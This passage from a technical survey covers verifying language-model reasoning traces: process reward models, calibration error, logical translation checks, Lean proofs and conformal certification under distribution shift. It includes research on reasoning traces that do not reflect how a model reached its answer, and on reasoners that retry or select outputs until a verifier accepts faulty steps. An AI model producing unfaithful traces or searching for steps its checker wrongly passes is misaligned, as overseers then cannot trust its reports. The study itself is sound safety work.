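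A valid step can also receive a low label. The equation $5x=6x-14$ in the correct trace is valid, but a weak completer that gets the remaining algebra wrong four times out of five would give it a soft label of about 0.2. *SCAN* (2025) attributes much of the noise in automatic labels to such limits of the completer.

In one of the physics traces, for example, the model had to determine whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. It answered "down", which is right because the added mass lowers the frequency, but its reason was that the amplitude, a different quantity, decreases. The step is perfect by the standard of later success, although it gives no valid argument for the answer.

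Only two of the 24 correct-answer traces with an error relied on such luck, in that they lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the others, the error was in an abandoned or repaired attempt, a side remark, or a calculation whose result did not affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition problems, where about 89% of the errors were not used to reach the final answer. According to the paper, step-validity scores are likely to predict the final answer poorly for models that backtrack this much.

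The term "process reward model" is used for both standards. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers define it as a predictor of later success and others as a judge of each step. It adopts the second definition and uses only the position of the first error, because it is unclear what counts as a correct step after that error. Success is the natural standard for choosing which partial solution to continue, but someone who will read or reuse the steps needs them to be valid.

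### Calibrated scores

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency: of all steps that score 0.8, 80% are good. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts scores into $B$ bins and averages the gaps,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ steps fall in bin $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average score and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are good. Suppose 60 steps score 0.9 and 48 of them are good, while 40 steps score 0.3 and 12 of them are good. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is $0.6\times0.1=0.06$. "Good" can mean either valid or likely to succeed, and a score calibrated for one is generally not calibrated for the other.

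Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, chose later success. They sampled continuations from partial solutions by six models and compared the success rates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that CROP and ARES were also tested with. The scores were too high, especially on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The researchers then replaced the model's output layer with one that predicts a low, a middle and a high estimate of the success rate, trained on 500 problems. The table shows the ECE for three of the six models:

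| Model that continues the solution | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Some of the original gap probably reflects a change of standard rather than a bad verifier. A correct first step on an AIME problem deserves a high score for validity, but Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems, so its chance of reaching the right answer from that step is tiny. Park and colleagues note that the process reward model's input does not identify which model will finish the solution.

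Calibrated success estimates can be used to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, getting at least one success with probability $C$ takes about $\log(1-C)/\log(1-p)$ attempts. For $C=0.99$, that is 7 attempts at $p=0.5$ and 44 at $p=0.1$. When this rule used the raw scores, Llama-3.2-1B made about one attempt per problem and solved 23% of MATH500. With the calibrated scores, it solved 46%, close to the 48% it solved by always making 64 attempts, and used 64% as much compute.

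A success rate from a few continuations is itself uncertain. If 12 of 16 succeed, the estimate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.11. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM to predict a whole distribution for the success probability $q$:

$$q\sim\text{Beta}\big(\mu\kappa,\,(1-\mu)\kappa\big),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

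Here $\mu$ is the mean score and $\kappa$ controls how tightly the distribution clusters around it. With $\mu=0.75$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.19 for $\kappa=4$ and 0.04 for $\kappa=99$. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to the observed count, such as 12 out of 16, rather than for matching the ratio 0.75.

BetaPRM was better than a standard process reward model at picking the best of 16 solutions, by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points across four benchmarks, depending on the underlying model. Its F1 score for finding wrong steps differed from the standard model's by only −0.6 to +1.2 points. One would expect this if later success and validity are different targets, although the error-finding test also ignored $\kappa$. Nothing guarantees that the predicted distribution is right for a given step.

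*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, November 2026) calibrates against human step labels instead. Its verifier is a large language model with an added output layer that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. For each step in ProcessBench, the question is whether the step is correct given everything before it. Calibration on 100 labelled solutions reduced the step-level ECE from 0.073 to 0.011.

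It made almost no difference to finding errors. The verifier's F1 score for locating the first wrong step was 0.770 without labels and 0.772 with them, and its AUROC stayed at 0.972. Two rival verifiers reached almost the same ECE after calibration but had clearly lower F1 scores:

| Verifier, with 100 labelled solutions | ECE | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's model | 0.011 | 0.772 |
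| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.012 | 0.722 |
| Ordinary language-model judge | 0.015 | 0.682 |

### Why good calibration bounds no error rate

A verifier can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that any constant score equal to the base rate has an ECE of 0. If 90% of steps are correct and a verifier scores every step 0.9, for example, its ECE is 0, but any cut-off accepts either every step or none. The ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is a similar case, because predicting failure nearly every time is almost always right.

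With perfect calibration, at most 5% of the steps that score at least 0.95 are wrong on average. But accepting these steps could still let through most of the wrong steps in a dataset, and the errors add up over the steps of a trace.

Measured calibration is weaker still, because ECE averages over all scores. An ECE of 0.011 is compatible with a bin that holds 5% of the steps and has an average score of 0.95, but in which only 73% of steps are correct ($0.05\times0.22=0.011$). A user who accepts only steps from that bin would see 27% errors instead of the expected 5%. The average can also hide miscalibration on whole groups of problems. On hard mathematics problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor's model gave final answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

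Bounding an error rate requires choosing a cut-off by counting errors on labelled examples, as conformal methods do. This works with uncalibrated scores too.

### Translating steps into logic

A formal check replaces the annotator's judgment with a proof. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies such a check to prose. It uses a language model to translate each step into a logical formula, then uses the solver Z3 to test whether the formula follows from what the trace has established so far.

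In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to a document, children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent, and the task is to determine whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. One step in the trace is the claim that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from his birth year alone, so the language model proposes a missing premise: a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Z3 confirms that the claim follows once this premise is added. A second language model can judge whether such premises are acceptable.

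There are four possible outcomes. A trace is *valid* if every step follows from the premises. A step is a *contradiction* if the established statements imply its opposite, for example if the trace ended by denying that Charlie qualifies. A step is *ungrounded* if the system finds no consistent premises that support it, and *untranslatable* if the system cannot express it in the logic that Z3 accepts.

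The difference between a contradicted claim and an ungrounded one can be subtle. According to the paper, a claim that Charlie is at most 15 would contradict the added premise. As written, though, the premise only establishes that Charlie is at most 18, which is compatible with being at most 15, so the claim should be judged ungrounded. A contradiction would also require a premise establishing that Charlie is at least 17.

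Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column of the table follows from their other figures:

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Correct answers among these | Correct answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

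On logic puzzles, passing the check is strong evidence of a right answer. On biomedical questions, accuracy is only 4 percentage points higher for traces that pass, and most traces that fail still have correct answers. Because these figures use final answers to evaluate a test of validity, they don't measure how many rejected traces contained a bad step. Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. When the model could revise its reasoning after seeing the errors, the pass rates rose to 60%, 33% and 25%, but answer accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

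Prose reasoning rarely states every premise it uses. Without the step that generates missing premises, only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of traces passed. But generating premises can introduce errors, because the system may invent whatever premise a bad step needs to pass. The language-model judge accepted 84 to 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset, and rated 87 to 96% of the premises taken from documents as supported by the text.

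Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the formulas follow from the premises. The language model may have mistranslated the step. If it translated each step faithfully 98% of the time, independently, about 18% of ten-step traces would contain a mistranslation. Z3 cannot detect these errors, so its yes-or-no verdict does not reflect uncertainty about the translation, whereas an entailment model's score would reflect that model's uncertainty about the step.

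### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

Translation is much less of a problem when the whole argument is in a formal language from the start. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, which Alpöge had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that they had certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks.

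The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function $\zeta$ equals zero:

$$\text{if }\zeta(s)=0\text{ and }s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\text{ then }\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

No statistical check of individual steps could establish a result of this length. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, 17 million lines would contain 17 errors on average. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks every inference, so nobody has to read all the lines or trust whoever wrote them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this checking lets mathematicians build on the work of people they have never met, and on proofs written by AI.

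Lean's verdict is yes or no, but it avoids the brittleness of a score cut-off because no step can narrowly miss a threshold, as 0.79 misses 0.80, and running the check again gives the same result. If the kernel rejects a correct argument because it skips a detail, the author can add the detail. Everyday inferences such as the one about Sarah's evening run cannot be repaired this way, because their premises leave room for doubt.

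*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a web page by the company noze, lists three things that people still have to check. The proof may assume extra axioms, which a Lean command can reveal. It may contain shortcuts, such as the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim without proof. And the formal statement may differ from the conjecture it is supposed to express.

That last risk is the translation problem that VeriCoT has at every step, but here it is limited to one short statement and its definitions. Suppose someone formalized the Riemann hypothesis so that it covered only zeros with real part above 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be true and easy to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year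 before the proof, so readers could compare the new theorem with a version that nobody had written to suit it.

### Do the written steps reflect how the model got its answer?

A trace can satisfy any of these standards and still leave out what determined the model's answer. The omission doesn't affect a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how the model produced it, but it matters to someone who reads a trace to find out why a model reached a decision or what it will do in a similar case.

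*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses a model's internal state to estimate how likely the model already is to give a particular answer, and compares this estimate with the text of each step. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 working on one logic problem, the estimate was above 0.8 from the first step. The model then wrote more than 30 further steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path", and each changed the estimate by less than 0.01. These steps were logically valid, so a soundness check should pass them, but by this measure they came after the answer had formed.

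The reverse also occurs. While Llama 3.1 8B was solving a mathematics problem, the estimate jumped from 0.12 to 0.67 between two steps, although the text only described substituting $x=3$ into an equation. In another case, the internal estimate and the written reasoning supported different answers. The model later resumed writing consistent steps without any mention of a change.

The estimate is a proxy, so a high probability at step 1 does not prove that the later steps had no effect. Sorting such cases takes judgment. Annotators who sorted them into five categories had an agreement score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect, so tests of whether reasoning is faithful also have a labelling problem.

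## How many labelled examples are needed, and does the guarantee survive a new task?

CROP can set a cut-off with as few as 19 labelled traces at a 5% target, but its prefixes may then be very short. Balaji studied how much a verifier can certify with a few dozen to a few hundred labelled problems. The experiments used seven open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five verifier scores and about 37,000 graded traces.

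Balaji's procedures accept or reject whole traces, and a trace counts as wrong if its final answer is wrong, so the measured rates don't apply to steps. The same mathematics can also be used for steps, because it only involves counting labelled errors among accepted items. A team could replace "accepted trace" with "non-empty prefix" and "wrong answer" with "contains a wrong step", as long as it fixes the cut-offs in advance and uses one trace per problem.

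Balaji's bound applies only to accepted traces, whereas CROP's covers all traces. In all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration draws, the error rate among accepted traces is at most $\alpha$. The target $\alpha$ is useful only if it is below the model's overall error rate, since otherwise accepting every trace would meet it.

### The certification floor

Suppose a cut-off accepts $k$ calibration traces and all of them are correct. If the true error rate among accepted traces were above $\alpha$, the chance of seeing $k$ correct traces would be less than $(1-\alpha)^k$. A single test at level $\delta$ therefore needs $(1-\alpha)^k\le\delta$. The standard procedure tries $G$ cut-offs and keeps the most generous one that passes, so the union bound leaves each test only $\delta/G$. Solving $(1-\alpha)^k\le\delta/G$ gives the certification floor:

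$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(G/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and $G=20$, this is $5.298/0.1054\approx50.3$, so the procedure needs 51 accepted traces without a single error. The floor rises quickly for stricter targets, shown here for $\delta=0.1$:

| Target $\alpha$ | Error-free traces, one cut-off | Error-free traces, 20 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 24 |
| 10% | 22 | 51 |
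| 5% | 45 | 104 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 |

These counts include only accepted traces, so a verifier that accepts half of all traces needs twice as many labels. Errors among the accepted traces raise the requirement further. If 5% of them are wrong, certifying a 10% target with 20 cut-offs takes about 195 accepted traces.

The floor can be hard to reach even for an accurate model. Qwen3-8B got about 9% of its answers wrong, and Balaji calibrated on 74 problems. Certifying a 9% error rate required 58 accepted traces with no errors, which left 16 to reject. About seven of the 74 answers were wrong, so the verifier had to rank all seven among the 16 lowest. Its scores were only slightly better than guessing, and the procedure almost always abstained.

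A better formula would not reduce the minimum number of labelled examples much. For a fixed cut-off, the procedure uses an exact binomial test, and Balaji notes that no other non-randomized test based on the error count is more powerful. The avoidable part of the minimum comes from dividing $\delta$ by 20.

### Valid procedures that are wrong when they speak

A procedure that is valid with probability $1-\delta$ can still be wrong in most of the certificates it issues. Let $P_{\text{fire}}$ be the fraction of calibration draws in which it issues one. Abstaining is never an error, so every failure happens in a draw with a certificate, and

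$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{issued})=\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{P_{\text{fire}}}\le\frac{\delta}{P_{\text{fire}}}.$$

If the procedure issues a certificate in half of all draws and $\delta=0.1$, at most 20% of its certificates are wrong. If it issues one in 10% of draws or fewer, the bound is 100%.

That extreme is possible. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and the target error rate is 10%. A procedure could ignore the data, accept every trace in 5% of draws and abstain in the other 95%. It would fail in only 5% of draws, so it would be valid at $\delta=0.1$, but every certificate it issued would be wrong.

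Balaji tested the standard procedure in a simulation, where the true error rate is known. Scores for right and wrong traces came from two overlapping bell curves, with the overlap set by the verifier's AUROC. Each row of the table covers 20,000 calibration draws with $\delta=0.1$:

| Model's error rate | AUROC | Labelled traces | Target | Draws with a certificate | Draws with a wrong certificate | Certificates that are wrong |
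|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 55.8% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11.2% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |

In every setting, the procedure failed in at most 0.3% of all draws, far below the permitted 10%. But in the last row, more than two-thirds of the certificates it issued were wrong. In another setting, it issued only two certificates in 20,000 draws, and both were wrong.

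When a certificate was wrong, the median true error rate was only 4 to 12% above the target in relative terms, so a typical failure at an 11% target means a true rate of about 12%. Still, someone who holds a certificate needs to know how often the procedure would have issued one, and papers that report only average results leave this out.

### Starting at the floor

On real traces, the standard procedure mostly abstained. Balaji used GSM8K word problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, and set the target at three-quarters of each model's error rate. The main comparison tested three scores on each of the seven models, based on the probabilities the model gave its own words, words decoded from its intermediate layers, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on its internal activity). Across the 21 model-score pairs, the procedure issued a certificate in 10% of draws and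 accepted 5% of traces on average, counting abstentions as zero.

The standard procedure divides $\delta$ by 20 because it takes its cut-offs from the calibration scores and may choose any that pass. Balaji's alternative, FS-floor, avoids the division by fixing the cut-offs and their order in advance:

1. Use training traces to set cut-offs that accept the top 2%, 4%, and so on up to 100% of traces.
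2. Skip every cut-off that would accept fewer than $c$ times the single-test floor, where $c$ is a number from 1 to 4 chosen by simulation before calibration.
3. Test the remaining cut-offs from strictest to loosest, each at the full level $\delta$.
4. Stop at the first failed test and use the last cut-off that passed, or abstain if none did.

If FS-floor ends on a cut-off whose true error rate is above $\alpha$, the first such cut-off in the list must have passed its test. A test at level $\delta$ passes that cut-off with probability at most $\delta$. This bound holds even if the error rate rises and falls along the list.

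The procedure skips the strictest cut-offs because they accept too few traces to pass any test, so starting with them would stop it at once. With 154 calibration traces, a 12% target and $\delta=0.1$, the single-test floor is 19 accepted traces. The simulation for a verifier with an AUROC of 0.82 gave $c=4$, so testing starts at the cut-off that accepts the top half, or about 77 traces. That test passes if at most five of the 77 are wrong. Starting at the floor would allow no errors, and on real traces with a more lenient target it accepted fewer traces than the standard procedure did.

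With the error limit set at three-quarters of the model's error rate, FS-floor raised average coverage from 5% to 16% of traces and the share of draws that produced a certificate from 10% to 28%. It accepted more traces than the standard procedure for all 21 pairs. Cutting the standard procedure's list from 20 cut-offs to five raised its coverage only to 7%. A single test at FS-floor's starting point reached 10%, and continuing to looser cut-offs raised coverage to 16%.

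FS-floor's only bound on the share of issued certificates that are wrong is $\delta/P_{\text{fire}}$. In the simulated setting where 52% of the standard procedure's certificates were wrong, about 18% of FS-floor's were wrong. But in the easiest setting, FS-floor's share was higher, at about 6% compared with 0.3% for the standard procedure, because FS-floor abstains less and accepts sets closer to the target.

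### What more labels buy

More labels help a good verifier much more than a weak one. Balaji simulated FS-floor with a target of 12% for a model whose error rate was 16%. With a verifier whose AUROC was 0.76, FS-floor issued a certificate in most draws once it had about 200 labelled problems, and accepted half of all traces once it had about 500. With a verifier whose AUROC was 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough for it to accept half.

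A team can run this simulation before paying for calibration labels, using the verifier's AUROC and the model's error rate on training traces. On the real data, its forecasts of how often FS-floor would issue a certificate were off by an average of 10 percentage points, and the actual rate averaged 28%. The forecasts still ranked the 21 pairs fairly well. A low forecast is a reason to improve the verifier before labelling more traces. In these experiments, the probe certified two to three times as many traces as scores based on features that people can inspect did.

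### When only some outputs have been checked

A team can sometimes stop labelling early without changing the cut-off. In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider a system that ranks many candidate solutions to a problem and returns the top few. Calibration sets how many to return so that at least one is acceptable with a chosen probability. The obvious method is to check each calibration problem's solutions in ranked order until one is acceptable, which can take hundreds of checks.

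Their method checks the top candidate for every problem, then the second candidate for every unresolved problem, and so on. Suppose there are five problems, and we want to know how many candidates the system must return per problem so that at least four problems get an acceptable one. Only one problem has an acceptable first candidate, so returning one is not enough. Three more have an acceptable second candidate, so the answer is two. Finding this takes nine checks, whereas finishing every search would take 17. The fifth problem remains unresolved, but its result could not change the answer.

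The method always gives the same result as complete checking, so the conformal guarantee is unchanged. In the main experiments, it used 15 to 82% fewer checks than finishing one problem at a time and stopping once the answer was settled. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, with up to 256 solutions to each of 300 problems and an 80% target, the average fell from 8,385 checks to 1,523. With a 90% target, the reduction was 40% instead of 82%, because the method had to search further down each list.

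Yu and colleagues mostly study checks that a team could do but chooses to skip. Their proof also covers a checker that cannot confirm some acceptable solutions. The first confirmed solution then comes at or after the first acceptable one, so the system errs toward returning too many candidates. The proof does not cover a checker that accepts wrong solutions, because the method treats every verdict as correct.

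A similar approach should work for CROP. Annotators could label only the steps kept by the strictest cut-off, then loosen the cut-off and label the steps this adds. With 199 traces and a 5% target, they could stop at the tenth failure, since no looser cut-off can qualify. If annotators can't tell whether a step is right, they can count it as wrong and the bound will still hold, because extra failures only make the cut-off stricter. Discarding hard-to-judge traces could invalidate the bound, because the remaining traces would probably be easier than future ones.

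### Thresholds that move to a new task

Balaji also applied the scores and cut-offs set on GSM8K, unchanged, to other tasks: science questions, common-sense questions, yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and logic puzzles. The target was each model's error rate on GSM8K. Across 72 combinations of model, task and score, the error rate among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

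Accepting every trace would have exceeded the target in all 45 of the harder cases and none of the easier ones, so the frozen certificates added very little. The median error rate among accepted traces was 94% of the new task's overall error rate. Four results for the probe illustrate this:

| Model and new task | Target | Error rate, all traces | Error rate, accepted traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, logic puzzles | 34% | 63% | 62% |
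| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 22% | 41% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, yes-or-no questions | 10% | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, science questions | 16% | 7% | 6% |

These results concern final answers, but filters for individual claims have the same weakness. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that when a claim filter's calibration data came from a different distribution, the filter frequently missed its target on all three datasets tested.

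A guarantee can fail even when the task and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated sets of multiple-choice answers to contain the right one 90% of the time. They then changed the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, or the numerical precision at which the model ran. On one benchmark, average coverage across eight small models was 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration and 63.9% when they didn't. Operators change such settings to save memory or serve more users, and may not think of this as changing the model. Exchangeability also fails if a system generates many traces and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest, a case Balaji tested separately.

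### Reweighting the calibration examples

If a team knows how the mix of inputs has changed, it can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each example by

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability of input }x\text{ in the new data}}{\text{probability of input }x\text{ in the calibration data}}.$$

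In their test on aircraft-wing noise, a shift in the inputs reduced the coverage of 90% intervals to 82.2%, and the correct weights restored it to 90.8%. Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which they estimate as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. Suppose a calibration set has 160 algebra traces and 40 geometry traces, but future problems will be half of each. The weights are 0.625 for algebra and 2.5 for geometry, so the effective sample size is about $200^2/312.5=128$ traces.

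The method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. This is fairly plausible for step labels if the input includes the problem and the full trace, because a step's soundness depends on that text, not on its dataset. The method also assumes that the weights are known and that every kind of new input can occur in the calibration data. If the calibration set has only algebra traces, for example, reweighting them cannot provide evidence about geometry. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant for label shift, where the share of faulty traces changes but faulty traces look the same as before. Label shift seems unlikely to explain Balaji's results, since the scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

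The weights are rarely known for text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate them from raw prompts. Instead, they convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from prompts for the new task. The new prompts do not need labels. If the two sets differ greatly, the standard weights can become so uneven that the method returns every possible answer, which is valid but useless. Lin and colleagues limit this by replacing the new prompt's weight with a value that depends only on the calibration prompts. For conformal risk control, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* proves a bound with a penalty proportional to the largest possible weight.

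Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study how not knowing the weights limits what can be certified. Their certificate must guarantee both a low error rate and that the system will answer at least a given share of questions, so a system can't qualify by abstaining on nearly everything. They prove that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, no amount of data makes it possible to match what could be certified with known weights. In 1,024 simulated settings, their procedure issued a certificate in 583 with known weights but in only eight with estimated ones. The guarantees held in every setting where it issued a certificate. When the procedure was moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, it issued no certificate.

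### Calibrating again, or by group

A team can avoid the weights entirely by labelling traces from the new task. This assumes only that the new labelled traces resemble future ones, but the old labels don't count towards the certification floor. If the verifier runs at a different precision, the team can rescore the old traces and keep their labels, but if the model that writes the traces changes, its new traces need new labels. For a known list of settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate each one separately and use the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. This protects against a switch between listed settings, but not against a switch to an unlisted one.

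Calibrating each group of problems separately helps when the mix of problems changes but each kind of problem stays the same. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, showed that a single threshold exceeded its 10% error target in up to 47% of trials after such a change. Their method gives each group its own threshold and divides $\delta$ among the groups. On science questions with the original mix, the share of trials over the target fell from 11% to zero for Qwen3-4B, but the model answered only 48% of questions instead of 85%. The method requires groups that a system can recognise before it knows the right answer, and it does not protect against a new kind of problem.

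Each group also needs enough labels. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that the minimum of 19 examples for a 95% guarantee applies to each group separately, and that merging small groups loses the guarantee for each individual group. A high-probability guarantee requires more examples. Salem and colleagues exclude groups with fewer than 30 examples, but with $\delta=0.05$ divided among five groups and a 10% error target, a group needs at least 44 answers to be certified, even if all of them are correct.

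## What happens when the reasoner searches for steps the verifier accepts?

A system can use a verifier to guide a model as well as to check its output. If the verifier rejects step 4 of a trace, the system can have the model rewrite that step until a version passes. The final trace contains the version that passed, so it no longer resembles the calibration traces. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's own feedback may cause this shift.

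### Retrying until a step passes

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of faulty steps, the tries are independent, and every version of a step the model tries is faulty. The chance that at least one passes is 18% after ten tries, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100.

Usually the model has some chance $p$ of writing a correct step on each try. If the verifier accepts every correct version and the system retries until something passes, the accepted version is faulty with probability

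$$\frac{0.02(1-p)}{0.02(1-p)+p}.$$

The share of accepted steps that are faulty is 2% for $p=0.5$, 15% for $p=0.1$ and 66% for $p=0.01$, so it is highest on the steps that the model finds hardest. With $p=0.01$ and a single try, the system accepts a faulty step about 2% of the time and abstains 97% of the time. Retrying turns those abstentions into acceptances, two-thirds of which are wrong. A bound like CROP's is vulnerable to retrying because it counts every abstention as a success.

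In practice, the reasoner's attempts are not independent. A verifier that rejects a mistake once will probably reject it again, which slows the search. But a model that reads the reason for a rejection may reword the step so that the same mistake passes.

### Picking the best of 32 traces

Best-of-$n$ selection is a milder form of search, in which a system generates $n$ traces and keeps the one with the highest verifier score. Choosing between two solutions by their ARES scores is the case $n=2$. Balaji tested best-of-$n$ selection on GSM8K word problems with two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B, and up to 32 candidates per problem. He set the cut-offs using unselected traces from half of the problems, with target error rates of 16% and 10%, then applied them to the selected traces from the other half.

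The table covers the four combinations that issued certificates often enough to measure. "Confidence" is the score based on the model's word probabilities. The last three columns give the error rate among accepted traces divided by the target, so a value above 1 means the error rate exceeded the target.

| Model and score | Draws with a certificate | 1 candidate | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
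| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |

With 32 candidates, the error rate was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four cases. In the worst case, about 15% of accepted traces were wrong when the target was 10%.

Overall, the procedure missed its target in at most 5.6% of calibration draws, below the permitted $\delta$ of 10%, but only because it abstained in most draws.

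Selection weakens a cut-off partly because it gives each problem many chances to pass. Suppose 10% of ordinary traces score above the cut-off. If the 32 candidates for a problem were independent, 97% of problems would have at least one candidate above it, so the cut-off would reject almost none of the selected traces.

Picking the trace with the highest score can also lower accuracy. For Qwen3-4B with the probe, the selected trace was correct most often with two candidates, and about 3 percentage points less often with 32. For Qwen3.5-4B with the probe, accuracy kept rising up to 32 candidates, which explains why this combination stayed within its target. These estimates are very uncertain, and Balaji draws no firm conclusion about which score is safest to use for selection.

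### Calibrating on selected traces

The team can restore the guarantee by treating the search as part of the model. For each calibration problem, it generates 32 traces and keeps and labels only the one with the highest score. Calibration and future traces then go through the same selection, so they are exchangeable again. This takes 32 times as much generation but no extra labels.

The correction usually reduces coverage, the share of traces that the rule accepts. With 32 candidates, the corrected rule accepted at most 0.5% of traces in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B with the probe, coverage rose from 9% to 22% because selection had cut the model's error rate to 12%, below the 16% target.

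The same correction should work for CROP with a retry loop if the team fixes the loop in advance, including the number of tries and the wording of the feedback. It cannot help if the team does not know how people will search, because someone who runs 1,000 tries against the calibrated verifier instead of 32 changes the distribution again.

### Verifiers that can withstand any search

Balcan and colleagues study what is needed to learn a verifier that works however the reasoner searches. Their learner picks from a family $H$ of candidate verifiers. Each candidate checks a trace step by step and either accepts every step or stops at the first one it rejects.

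Simple verifiers offer no protection against a reasoner that searches for steps the verifier accepts. They are trained on traces from some source, each labelled with its first faulty step or as correct. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, the learned verifier must correctly locate the first fault, or accept the trace if it is correct, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new traces from that source.

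If $H$ is finite and contains a perfect verifier, the learner can choose any candidate that makes no mistake on the training traces. A candidate whose true error rate is at least $\varepsilon$ gets through $m$ independent traces without a mistake with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. By the union bound, the chance that any such candidate survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives

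$$m\ge\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

For a million candidates and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, this is $20\times(13.82+3.00)\approx336.2$, so 337 traces are enough. A billion candidates would need only 138 more.

The formula is less encouraging for real verifiers. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the bound requires about 1.6 trillion labelled traces. Balcan and colleagues also prove a version for infinite families, which replaces $\ln|H|$ with the product of the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, and the logarithm of the maximum trace length.

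### Learning from every possible wrong turn

A trustable verifier must meet a much stronger standard. On all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems, it must accept every reference solution and reject every other trace, including traces unlike any in the training data. On problems where this holds, a reasoner cannot get a faulty trace accepted, however many times it tries.

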